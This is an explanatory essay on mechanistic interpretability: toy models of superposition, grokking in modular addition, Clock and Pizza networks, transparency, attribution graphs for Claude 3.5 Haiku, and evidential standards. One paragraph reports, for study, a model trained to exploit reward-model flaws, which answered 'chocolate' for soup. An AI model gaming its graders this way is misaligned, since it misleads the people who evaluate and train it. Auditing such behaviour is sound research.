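Causal tracing left much unexplained about how GPT-J stores facts, and the model is too large for anyone to examine completely. Researchers who want a complete explanation often study a toy model instead, a very small or artificial network that they can fully understand. Some toy models serve as counterexamples. Makelov and colleagues used a three-unit model to show that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason, and their point holds whatever large networks are like. Other toy models are meant to show what happens inside large networks, so their usefulness depends on how closely they resemble those networks.

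### Five features in two dimensions

Some neurons respond to unrelated things, like the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes a reason for this. It uses "feature" to mean roughly a property of the input that would reliably have its own neuron in a large enough network, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. If there are more useful features than neurons, a network may store them as overlapping directions in its activations. The paper calls this superposition.

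Their toy model takes a list of feature values x, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to rebuild the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called the bias. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving some features more weight than others. In the artificial inputs, each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

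Elhage and colleagues trained the model to represent five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

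In the pentagon, each entry of WᵀW measures the overlap between two features' directions. If the directions have length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a feature with itself, cos 72° ≈ 0.309 for neighbouring corners, and cos 144° ≈ −0.809 for corners further apart. A bias of −0.309 for every feature would cancel the overlap between neighbours.

| Features present (value 1) | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
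|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When feature 1 occurs alone, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two sums are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The model recovers the right feature, but its output is too small.

Features 1 and 3 point in largely opposite directions, so they nearly cancel. Each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which becomes 0. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.309 from each, for a total of 0.618, or 0.309 after the bias. The output therefore contains only feature 2, which was not in the input.

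Sparsity determines how often features collide in this way. The next table compares the pentagon with storing two features perfectly and dropping the other three. It assumes that every feature present has the value 1 and that all five are equally important.

| Features present | Average squared error, pentagon | Average squared error, two features stored | How often at 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
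| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.80 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 0.001% |

The pentagon does better when one or two features are present and worse when more than two are, which happens less than 1% of the time at 90% sparsity. ReLU also matters because it removes the small negative errors that overlapping directions cause. Without ReLU, the model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

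### When a false model can explain

Unlike small artificial models, real networks don't receive a ready-made list of independent features, and they do more than copy their input. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions in a model idealizations. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, distinguish three types, each with its own justification. Galilean idealization makes a problem easier to solve, and scientists hope to remove the simplification later. Minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that matter most. Multiple-models idealization uses several models with different distortions because no single model serves every purpose, much as a researcher might keep sparse autoencoders of several sizes.

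The superposition model is partly Galilean, since two dimensions make the result easy to draw and calculate. It is also partly minimalist, because Elhage and colleagues deliberately made its features sparse, more numerous than its neurons and unequal in importance, as they think real features are. Reading the model as minimalist means making the causal claim that whatever it leaves out makes little difference to whether superposition occurs.

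The philosopher Will Fleisher defends explanations of AI systems on the ground that falsehoods alone don't disqualify a model. Critics of LIME, which explains a network using a simple linear model, object that the linear model computes a different function from the network and sometimes gives different outputs. They conclude that LIME offers rationalisations that give little real understanding.

Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, yet learning it helps students understand gases better. Fleisher argues that LIME's linear model is a similar idealization. It is simple enough to grasp, it marks unimportant inputs by setting their influence to zero, and it isolates one causal pattern. For example, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

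A misleading model can also have these virtues, so Fleisher treats them only as evidence, to be weighed alongside how well the model predicts. *SIDEs* (2024) describes a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The modellers later dropped the assumption because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Physicists know when they can ignore the forces between molecules, but the distance that nitrogen travels from roads mattered to the question the Dutch model was meant to answer.

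Fleisher's defence works better for LIME than for toy networks. A researcher can compare LIME's linear model with the network it describes and count the disagreements. The pentagon of five features in the toy network doesn't describe any particular large network, so researchers can't compare it with one until someone says which parts of the large network correspond to those features.

### How possibly and how actually

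Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, ask what could justify a toy model's false assumptions. Some toy models belong to a well-confirmed theory. A physicist can calculate the Earth's orbit as if the Sun and the Earth were alone, then use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and work out how much error the simplification introduced. Reutlinger and colleagues call such models embedded and argue that they can explain how something actually happens.

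Autonomous toy models have no such theory behind them. The economist Thomas Schelling put two groups of agents on a grid and had each agent move if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours belonged to its own group. Segregated neighbourhoods formed even though the agents would have preferred mixed ones. The model ignores income and assumes that everyone can always move, and no confirmed theory predicts how much these assumptions matter. Reutlinger and colleagues therefore take it to explain how segregation could arise, not how it did arise in a real city such as Chicago. They make this claim about only some autonomous models.

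The superposition model is closer to Schelling's. Researchers know exactly how any network computes its output and adjusts its weights, but they can't predict from this what a network will learn once it has more layers, a real task and features that tend to occur together. The toy model does have one advantage over a grid of imaginary agents, which is that it is itself a neural network with trained weights, so it shows that training can produce superposition.

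The pentagon therefore supports the claim that superposition is a possible cause of neurons with mixed responses in large models. Elhage and colleagues also caution that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspect that the neat geometry is partly peculiar to their toy model.

### Looking for superposition in large models

Small models can show how large models might work, but researchers need evidence from large models to show that they actually work that way. Simple arithmetic provides some evidence about a language model's output. GPT-2 small computes scores for 50,257 tokens from 768 numbers, so the directions for its tokens cannot all be at right angles to one another. That does not show how the model stores features in its middle layers.

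Superposition would explain why sparse autoencoders can find many more readable features than a layer has neurons, and why some of the curve detectors they find in InceptionV1 match no single neuron. But the number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so it is a weak test of the superposition hypothesis.

The pentagon suggests a more severe test. If two features overlap with a third, switching both on should produce a false trace of the third, and the size of the overlap should predict the size of the error. The combinations that cause the largest errors should also be rare in ordinary text. A dictionary that had little to do with how the model stores information would be unlikely to predict these errors.

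Superposition also makes it harder to read a network's weights. In the pentagon, WᵀW connects feature 1 to output 2 with a strength of 0.309, although the two features are unrelated. The connection exists only because they share two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study such connections and consider them a central obstacle to moving from attribution graphs, which trace why a model gave one particular answer, to a general account of its circuits. Their note also uses toy models, so it shows what to look for in a large model but not how common it is there.

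Interventions can show that a feature causes an output without showing what the feature's role is. In the small model, switching on features 1 and 3 together changes output 2 from 0 to 0.309, so both are causes of output 2 by Woodward's definition, but their role is not to signal feature 2. To support a claim about the causal role of such a connection in a large model, a researcher would have to show that it helps produce the right output on ordinary inputs.

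### A network that learned to add

Elhage and colleagues designed their toy model to show one phenomenon. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues instead trained a small network on a task and worked out the method it had learned. The task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. They used 113 in place of 12, and the network was a one-layer Transformer with 512 MLP neurons.

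The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right and nearly all of the others wrong, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose quickly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotation:

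1. It turns each number into an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Its attention and MLP layers combine these values, using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, to get the sine and cosine of the total angle. Here the total is 420°, which is the same as 60°.
3. It scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between the total angle and c's own angle. The score is 1 for the right answer, 2, and lower for every other.
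4. It does this at several speeds at once and adds up the scores.

In symbols, for a clock with P hours, the score for c is

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

Step 4 separates the right answer from its neighbours. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer scores 1 at every speed. The wrong answer 3 scores 0.87 at normal speed (k = 1) and −0.87 at five times that speed. The scores at these two speeds add up to 2 for the right answer and 0 for 3. The trained network used five speeds, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

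The researchers had four lines of evidence. The network's weights and activations repeated at regular intervals, as the account predicts. The weights leading to the output read sines and cosines of a + b from the MLP layer. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula at a single speed. Finally, in ablations, deleting any of the five speeds from the logits significantly increased the error, while deleting everything except the five speeds reduced it by 70%.

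The ablations make this a severe test, because if the account were wrong, removing almost everything it implies is irrelevant would very probably have damaged the network. The account therefore supports a mechanism claim about this network, including its parts, what they compute and how they fit together.

It also let Nanda and colleagues follow the mechanism as it formed. Throughout training, they measured the model's error when it used only the five final speeds (restricted loss) and its error on the training sums when those speeds were removed (excluded loss).

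| Phase | Epochs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Error on the training sums fell, and the network made no use of the five speeds. |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on rotation. Accuracy on new sums hardly changed. |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers, and error on new sums dropped suddenly. |

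*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* uses this case to show that interpretability can explain how networks learn as well as what they compute. The case supports the possibility that when an ability appears suddenly in a large model, it comes from a mechanism that formed gradually. To show that this happens in a particular language model, researchers would have to find the mechanism, measure it in copies of the model saved earlier in training, and check that it grew before the ability appeared. The measures here depended on knowing which speeds the finished network used. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when such a jump will occur, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

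### Clocks and pizzas

It makes sense to check whether the rotation algorithm extends to other small networks before extending it to language models. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add on a 59-hour clock. A standard one-layer Transformer learned rotation, which they call the Clock algorithm. A similar network with constant attention learned a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

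Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Pizza algorithm then finds the midpoint between the two numbers being added. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint falls in. The formulas for the score of an answer c differ by one factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

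The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, these four sums all equal 2:

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 210° (the same line) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 210° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | None, because the midpoint is the centre | 1 | 0 |

A Pizza network should therefore be less confident when its two numbers are far apart on the circle, and Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. The network compensates by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. When the researchers isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who expected a Clock and accepted a moderately good fit could therefore have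 missed the difference.

A network can perform the task perfectly with a mechanism other than the Clock, and details of its design affect which one it learns. This does not refute Nanda and colleagues, since a standard Transformer did learn the Clock. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, which has to multiply its inputs, while wider layers favoured the Pizza. Many networks learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer Transformers arranged their numbers in circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. If an explanation does not carry over from one layer to two, extending it to a language model requires further evidence.

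### Which details matter?

Zhong and colleagues' map of which settings lead to which algorithm supplies a small piece of the theory that autonomous toy models lack. It shows which changes to the network alter the result. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, hold that this knowledge is what allows a simple model to explain. On their account, the model explains because scientists can show why a whole class of systems behaves the same way regardless of the differences among them, not because it shares some features with the real system. Similarly, *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* argues that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system when both belong to the same such class.

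Clock and Pizza networks may belong to one class. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, 11 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Each circle in a network narrows down the answer as a remainder does, and together the circles identify it. An explanation of how such networks combine partial answers can therefore leave out the details of each network, though predicting which sums a network will handle poorly still requires them.

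Other recent work extends the findings to new tasks and kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studied an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures, and found that it too combines periodic features with the formulas for sums of angles. Multiplication had looked like an exception because earlier analyses found that networks used every speed instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of coordinates. On a 7-hour clock, every number except 0 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. Multiplying 2 by 6 therefore amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵ = 5, the right answer. Analysis in terms of such exponents showed that the network used only a few speeds and was adding. As with the Othello board, the first description had left out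 the simpler variable that the network used.

All of these networks learned a single kind of arithmetic. A language model learns ordinary addition, which does not wrap around, and learns it from text along with everything else. Researchers could make the toy models more realistic step by step, but that can make them harder to understand. Reutlinger and colleagues describe a sociologist's model of unemployment in Stockholm, with 87,924 agents based on real demographic data. It is far more realistic than Schelling's grid but far harder to grasp. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that scientists need not reverse an idealization completely to justify using it. By that standard, researchers could, for example, train small networks on ordinary sums written as text without reproducing a whole language model.

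The more direct way is to test the large model. Finding numbers on circles in its activations would show only that the information is there. A researcher could rotate the activations for one number by the angle that stands for 3. If the model adds by rotation, this should shift the answer by 3, whatever the original number. On a circle that repeats every ten, it should change the last digit but not the rough size of the answer. This result would support a causal-role claim about the circle. She could then compare sums whose numbers lie close together on the circle with sums whose numbers lie opposite each other. If the model's output is less certain for the second group, the model is probably using something closer to a Pizza than a Clock.

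## What kind of understanding does a circuit explanation give?

If a researcher ran those tests and found that a language model does add by rotating numbers on a circle, she would know the model's method, but perhaps not how its weights carry it out or why it got a particular sum wrong. A circuit explanation can provide one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

### Three ways for a program to be transparent

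Kästner and Crook, following Humphreys, call a system opaque to anyone who does not yet know its epistemically relevant elements. They add that one could define opacity by what a person grasps rather than knows. Grasping an element means being able to use it to draw inferences or make decisions. Someone who had memorised every weight in GPT-2 would still grasp very little of it.

The philosopher Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that slowing a computation down and examining each step, as Humphreys suggested, is not enough to make it transparent. Someone with the weights of a small image classifier can calculate every neuron's response to a new picture and still may not know why the network chose its label or how much each neuron contributed. Following one input also reveals little about how the network handles others. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency,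 each of which can exist without the others.

| Transparency | What a person knows | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | Climate modellers add so many unprincipled fixes to their code that its algorithm becomes unclear. |
| Structural | How the code carries out the algorithm | Errors in two standard cosmology packages went unnoticed until scientists compared their results. |
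| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | Cosmic rays flip bits in a telescope's electronics, which nobody could discover by reading the code. |

Engineers write the algorithm that trains a neural network, and the network learns another algorithm through that training. Creel complains that nobody knows how the learned algorithm in a deep network produces its results.

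### What the indirect object circuit makes transparent

Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small is a good test of these distinctions. It provides functional transparency for one task by showing that the model finds the name that occurs twice and outputs the other. The description is short enough to explain to anyone, and it correctly predicted a type of error.

The circuit explanation provides only partial structural transparency. If we treat the network's weights as its code, the explanation shows which heads perform which steps and how the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers. But the completeness tests showed that it leaves out some components that matter, and it explains some heads much better than others.

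The circuit gives little run transparency, because it describes what happens on average. Miller and colleagues found that it often failed to match the model on individual prompts. If GPT-2 small names the wrong person in one sentence, a researcher can use the circuit to decide where to look, but still has to patch activations on that prompt to find out what happened.

The benefit of a circuit explanation therefore depends on who uses it. Someone writing prompts can use the functional description without knowing what an attention head is. Someone who wants to change the behaviour needs the structural account and enough training to use it. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's summary of a contract learns almost nothing, because the circuit covers a different task.

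### Describing an algorithm and describing its parts

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for studying a system that processes information. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply these levels to neural networks. The level of computational theory specifies the system's goal. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system encodes its inputs and what it does with them, and the level of implementation describes how a physical device or a piece of software carries this out.

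For the network that learned modular addition, the goal is to add modulo 113, the algorithm is rotation, and the implementation is matrix multiplication on a chip. Clock and Pizza networks have the same goal but use different algorithms.

Davies and Khakzar point out that without interpretation one can say almost nothing at the middle level. One could call the activations "representations" and the whole calculation "the algorithm", but this would be true of any network. They distinguish semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs on those representations. The first can succeed while the second remains incomplete. For example, researchers know that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses this representation to choose moves, but they don't know how it works out which discs flip.

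A list of important components belongs to neither category. The 1,560 transistors that every game needed and the 17 components that appear in every circuit are parts of the implementation until someone describes what they do. A causal-role claim moves a part up a level by connecting it to a step in the algorithm, which a number such as head 16.9 does not do. Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's middle level and run transparency to his lowest. On this comparison, structural transparency is knowledge of how the two levels connect, which most circuit studies try to provide.

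### Understanding the network or understanding the world

People often use a network to learn about something else, such as a disease. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to this kind of understanding is weak evidence connecting the network to the thing it is supposed to be about, not the network's hidden workings. She calls this problem link uncertainty.

One imaginary network predicts skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so they could learn something from the network's predictions without following its calculations. Another predicts exam results from handwriting. Even a complete circuit for this network would leave open whether handwriting is related to ability, because the circuit only describes how the network gets from handwriting to a predicted result.

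On this view, circuits are less useful than one might expect to scientists who use networks as instruments. Still, looking inside a network can reveal that it relies on the wrong link. Creel describes how Google researchers generated images that a classifier would label "dumbbell" and found that many included arms lifting the weights. They inferred that the training data had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm. They could then add different pictures to the data.

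Interpretability researchers usually want to understand the network itself, so the network is the target and the circuit description is the model of it. Link uncertainty then concerns the evidence that the description fits the network, which patching and ablation are meant to provide. A clear diagram with little such evidence would give little understanding of the network.

### A stand-in for Claude

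The link is particularly important when researchers explain a network by studying a substitute for it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, in this way. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output. The companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, describes how to build one:

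1. Train an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. For Haiku it had 30 million features, of which only a few hundred are active at each token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks. The result is a replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, keep the attention patterns from the original model fixed, and add error terms that make up any difference between the two models.
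4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least, and group similar features by hand.

The calculation in step 4 is simple because step 3 holds most of the complicated parts of the model constant. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection for this prompt. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a "capital" feature has an activation of 1 and a connection of 2. They contribute 3 and 2, so together they add 5 to the input of the "Austin" feature.

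Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude produce words that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

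The last result is better evidence than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, because the graph implied one specific new answer, and the researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured any effects. The evidence would be stronger if the same California features led to "Los Angeles" when the prompt asked for the state's largest city. That would help rule out that the features simply promote the word "Sacramento".

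Another experiment examined planning in verse. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the next line. Steering these features changed the next line's final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. If the features only promoted a word wherever they were active, steering them at other positions should have had an effect too. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

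"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They describe the cases as existence proofs. The Dallas result therefore supports the claim that Claude sometimes reasons in two steps without writing them down, but it does not show how often.

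### Does explaining the stand-in explain the network?

A replacement model can differ considerably from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on texts where the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time.

The error terms remove this disagreement for the prompt under study, so the two models match exactly. Because the match is built in, it is not evidence that they work in the same way, and a difference in how they work shows up only when something is changed. Suppose the original squares its input and the stand-in doubles it. For an input of 3, the original gives 9 and the stand-in gives 6, so the researcher adds an error term of 3. If she then halves the input, the original gives 2.25, while the stand-in gives 3 plus the fixed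 error of 3, which is 6.

Ameisen and colleagues made such changes throughout the network. One layer after a change, the two models responded similarly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, more in the size of the effects than in their direction. They also compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the underlying model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore fairly good for identifying which features matter, but less reliable for estimating the size of their effects.

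Some of these checks are also weaker than they look. In the Haiku experiments, the researchers held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any effect before that layer had to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

The design of the transcoder can also hide steps. When the prompt was the analogy Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to what, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the shorter path misdescribes how it works.

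Creel discusses a simpler stand-in, the linear model that LIME fits around a single decision. She denies that the original system decides the way the linear model does, since it never builds a linear model. But she credits LIME with functional transparency about that decision, because it identifies the inputs that mattered. By the same reasoning, an attribution graph gives functional transparency about one answer. It gives structural transparency only if its features correspond to something in the network. Researchers have better means of checking this than LIME's users do, since they can change the network's insides as well as its inputs.

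In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation's steps to match the network's internal steps. They measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely the explanation's intermediate activations match the network's at each layer, over a set of inputs.

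This is the right distinction, but the measure does not capture it. With its error terms, a replacement model reproduces every activation of the original on the prompt it was built for, so it would have perfect explanatory faithfulness there. Yet Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may use different mechanisms. A better measure would also compare how the two models respond to the same change.

An explanation of the stand-in explains the network to the extent that experiments on the network itself support it. The Texas step has such support, but most of the other connections in the same graph do not, so they are less well established.

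A limited explanation may still be what someone needs. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Asked to name the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "chocolate". The graph contained a strong direct route from features for cooking to "chocolate", and a weak one through features for the graders' flaws in general. Suppressing the features for the graders' flaws changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor could not have distinguished the two routes from the answer alone. The difference matters because training the model to give better recipes might leave the general strategy in place.

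### Degrees of understanding in language models

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the same experiments to argue that the models, and not only the people studying them, understand something. They are arguing against the view that a language model only matches statistical patterns among words. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected, and propose three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of internal organisation.

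| Tier | What the model does | Main evidence | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Brings different descriptions of a thing under one feature | Steering the Golden Gate Bridge feature | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Connects features into facts and keeps track of changes | Editing the board | Othello-GPT |
| Principled | Replaces memorised cases with a rule | Ablating parts of the modular-addition network | One-layer Transformer trained only to add |

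They recommend asking which mechanism handles a given task, rather than assigning a whole model to one tier, because a single model may memorise some things, use crude shortcuts for others and have a general method for still others. Their conclusion therefore depends on causal evidence, since a memorised answer and a worked-out answer can have the same wording.

The evidence for the first tier is weaker than Beckmann and Queloz suggest. They accept that a feature represents something only if the model exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. The bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages and reaches its highest activations only for the bridge. But steering it made Claude falsely claim to be the bridge, which doesn't show that the feature explains Claude's success at a task. To show that Claude relies on the feature, a researcher would have to weaken it while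 Claude answers ordinary questions about the bridge and find that the answers get worse.

The Othello edits meet this standard much better, since they changed the network's moves to match the edited board. Beckmann and Queloz also make a new argument from the shape of the representation. When they projected the directions for the 64 squares into two dimensions, neighbouring squares lay close together, as on a real board. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and that Li and colleagues found a fainter version of the pattern in probes trained on random projections of the moves. Until someone intervenes on the arrangement, it adds little to the case.

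The causal evidence for the third tier is excellent, but the network is not a language model. Beckmann and Queloz reply that researchers have found circuits in large models as well, including circuits for addition. But Ameisen and colleagues, whose study they cite, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two routes. One estimates the rough size of the sum, and the other looks up the final digits, where 6 and 9 give a 5. Together they pick out 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as "several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedural program", although they also consider it consistent with a Clock algorithm that works at high and low precision. It is therefore unsettled whether Haiku has one rule for adding or several shortcuts.

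A stronger objection would remain even if the causal evidence were perfect. Beckmann and Queloz say that the addition circuit meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it relies on geometric facts, unifies many sums under one principle, compresses them, and gets new cases right. A simple hand-written program for modular addition also does all of this. Hardly anyone would say that the program understands addition, and learning more about its mechanism would not change that, since the mechanism is already fully known.

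They could answer that the network discovered the rule, whereas the engineer put it into the program. But this is a difference in how each system got the rule. Someone could copy the trained weights into a blank network, much as the Distill team set the weights of its curve detectors by hand, and the copy would work identically without having discovered anything.

A better answer starts from another of their premises, that understanding lets an agent cope with new circumstances. The engineer's program and the one-layer network add only when someone gives them two numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same features for explicit sums and in very different texts that require addition. This reuse distinguishes Claude from the program, and it is stronger evidence of understanding than the small network's perfect score. But the features belong to a stand-in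 for Claude, so the strength of this evidence depends on how well experiments on Claude itself confirm them.

Beckmann and Queloz's more cautious claim is that language models have the internal organisation needed for unification that resembles understanding. Better experiments could establish or refute this. Beckmann and Queloz also say that such organisation can justify attributing understanding to models in a non-metaphorical sense. This stronger claim also assumes that being able to unify and reuse information is enough for understanding, and no intervention on a network can test that assumption.

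## What standards of evidence have been proposed, and do papers meet them?

Since 2025, philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed several rules for what an interpretability paper should show, or at least state, before it makes a causal claim. Papers often don't state the assumptions behind their causal claims, though researchers could test many of those assumptions. No experiment can settle whether reusing a rule amounts to understanding, but most causal claims in these papers are more modest than that.

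A made-up paper makes the proposals easier to compare. In it, researchers patched every attention head in a language model on 1,000 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". Head 16.9 had the highest average score, 0.5, and they concluded that this head represents the capital and causes the model to name it.

### What a part carries and what it is about

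Williams and colleagues would start by clarifying the word "represents". They point out that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state is about. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content.

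The made-up paper has evidence about a vehicle, the head's output, but makes a claim about its content. The output might carry the capital or only the country. All the prompts ask for capitals, so the country and the capital always change together, and adding more such prompts couldn't show which one the output carries. The researchers could instead copy the head's output from the France run into a run on "The official language of Germany is". "French" should become more likely if the output carries the country, and "Paris" if it carries the capital.

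Williams and colleagues also want researchers to combine internal evidence with behavioural evidence. Following the philosophers Budding and Zednik, they argue that a model's behaviour can suggest and constrain hypotheses about its mechanism. If the model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, it may be giving each country's best-known city, in which case the head's function has little to do with capitals. Patching between France and Germany would not reveal this, because Paris and Berlin are each both the capital and the best-known city of their country.

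Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further. They consider internal methods too fragile to show whether language models have states like beliefs, desires or intentions, and want to reorient interpretability towards behaviour. They object to mapping circuits and directions onto these psychological categories, so their argument bears less on claims about head 16.9. Behavioural evidence also has limits, since it could not distinguish the Othello networks that use the board from those that do not.

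In the revised version of their paper, Williams and colleagues answer six objections to the claim that interpretability needs philosophy. One objection is that philosophers theorise from the armchair, and they reply that some philosophers now replicate experiments themselves. They concede that many philosophers know too little about the field and ask them to learn more. They answer the objection that their proposal is vague by recommending steps such as jointly supervised students and philosophers-in-residence at laboratories. They also answer two opposite objections, that philosophy has no record of helping and that interpretability researchers already use it. They point to influential work that cites philosophers of causation, but call it the exception.

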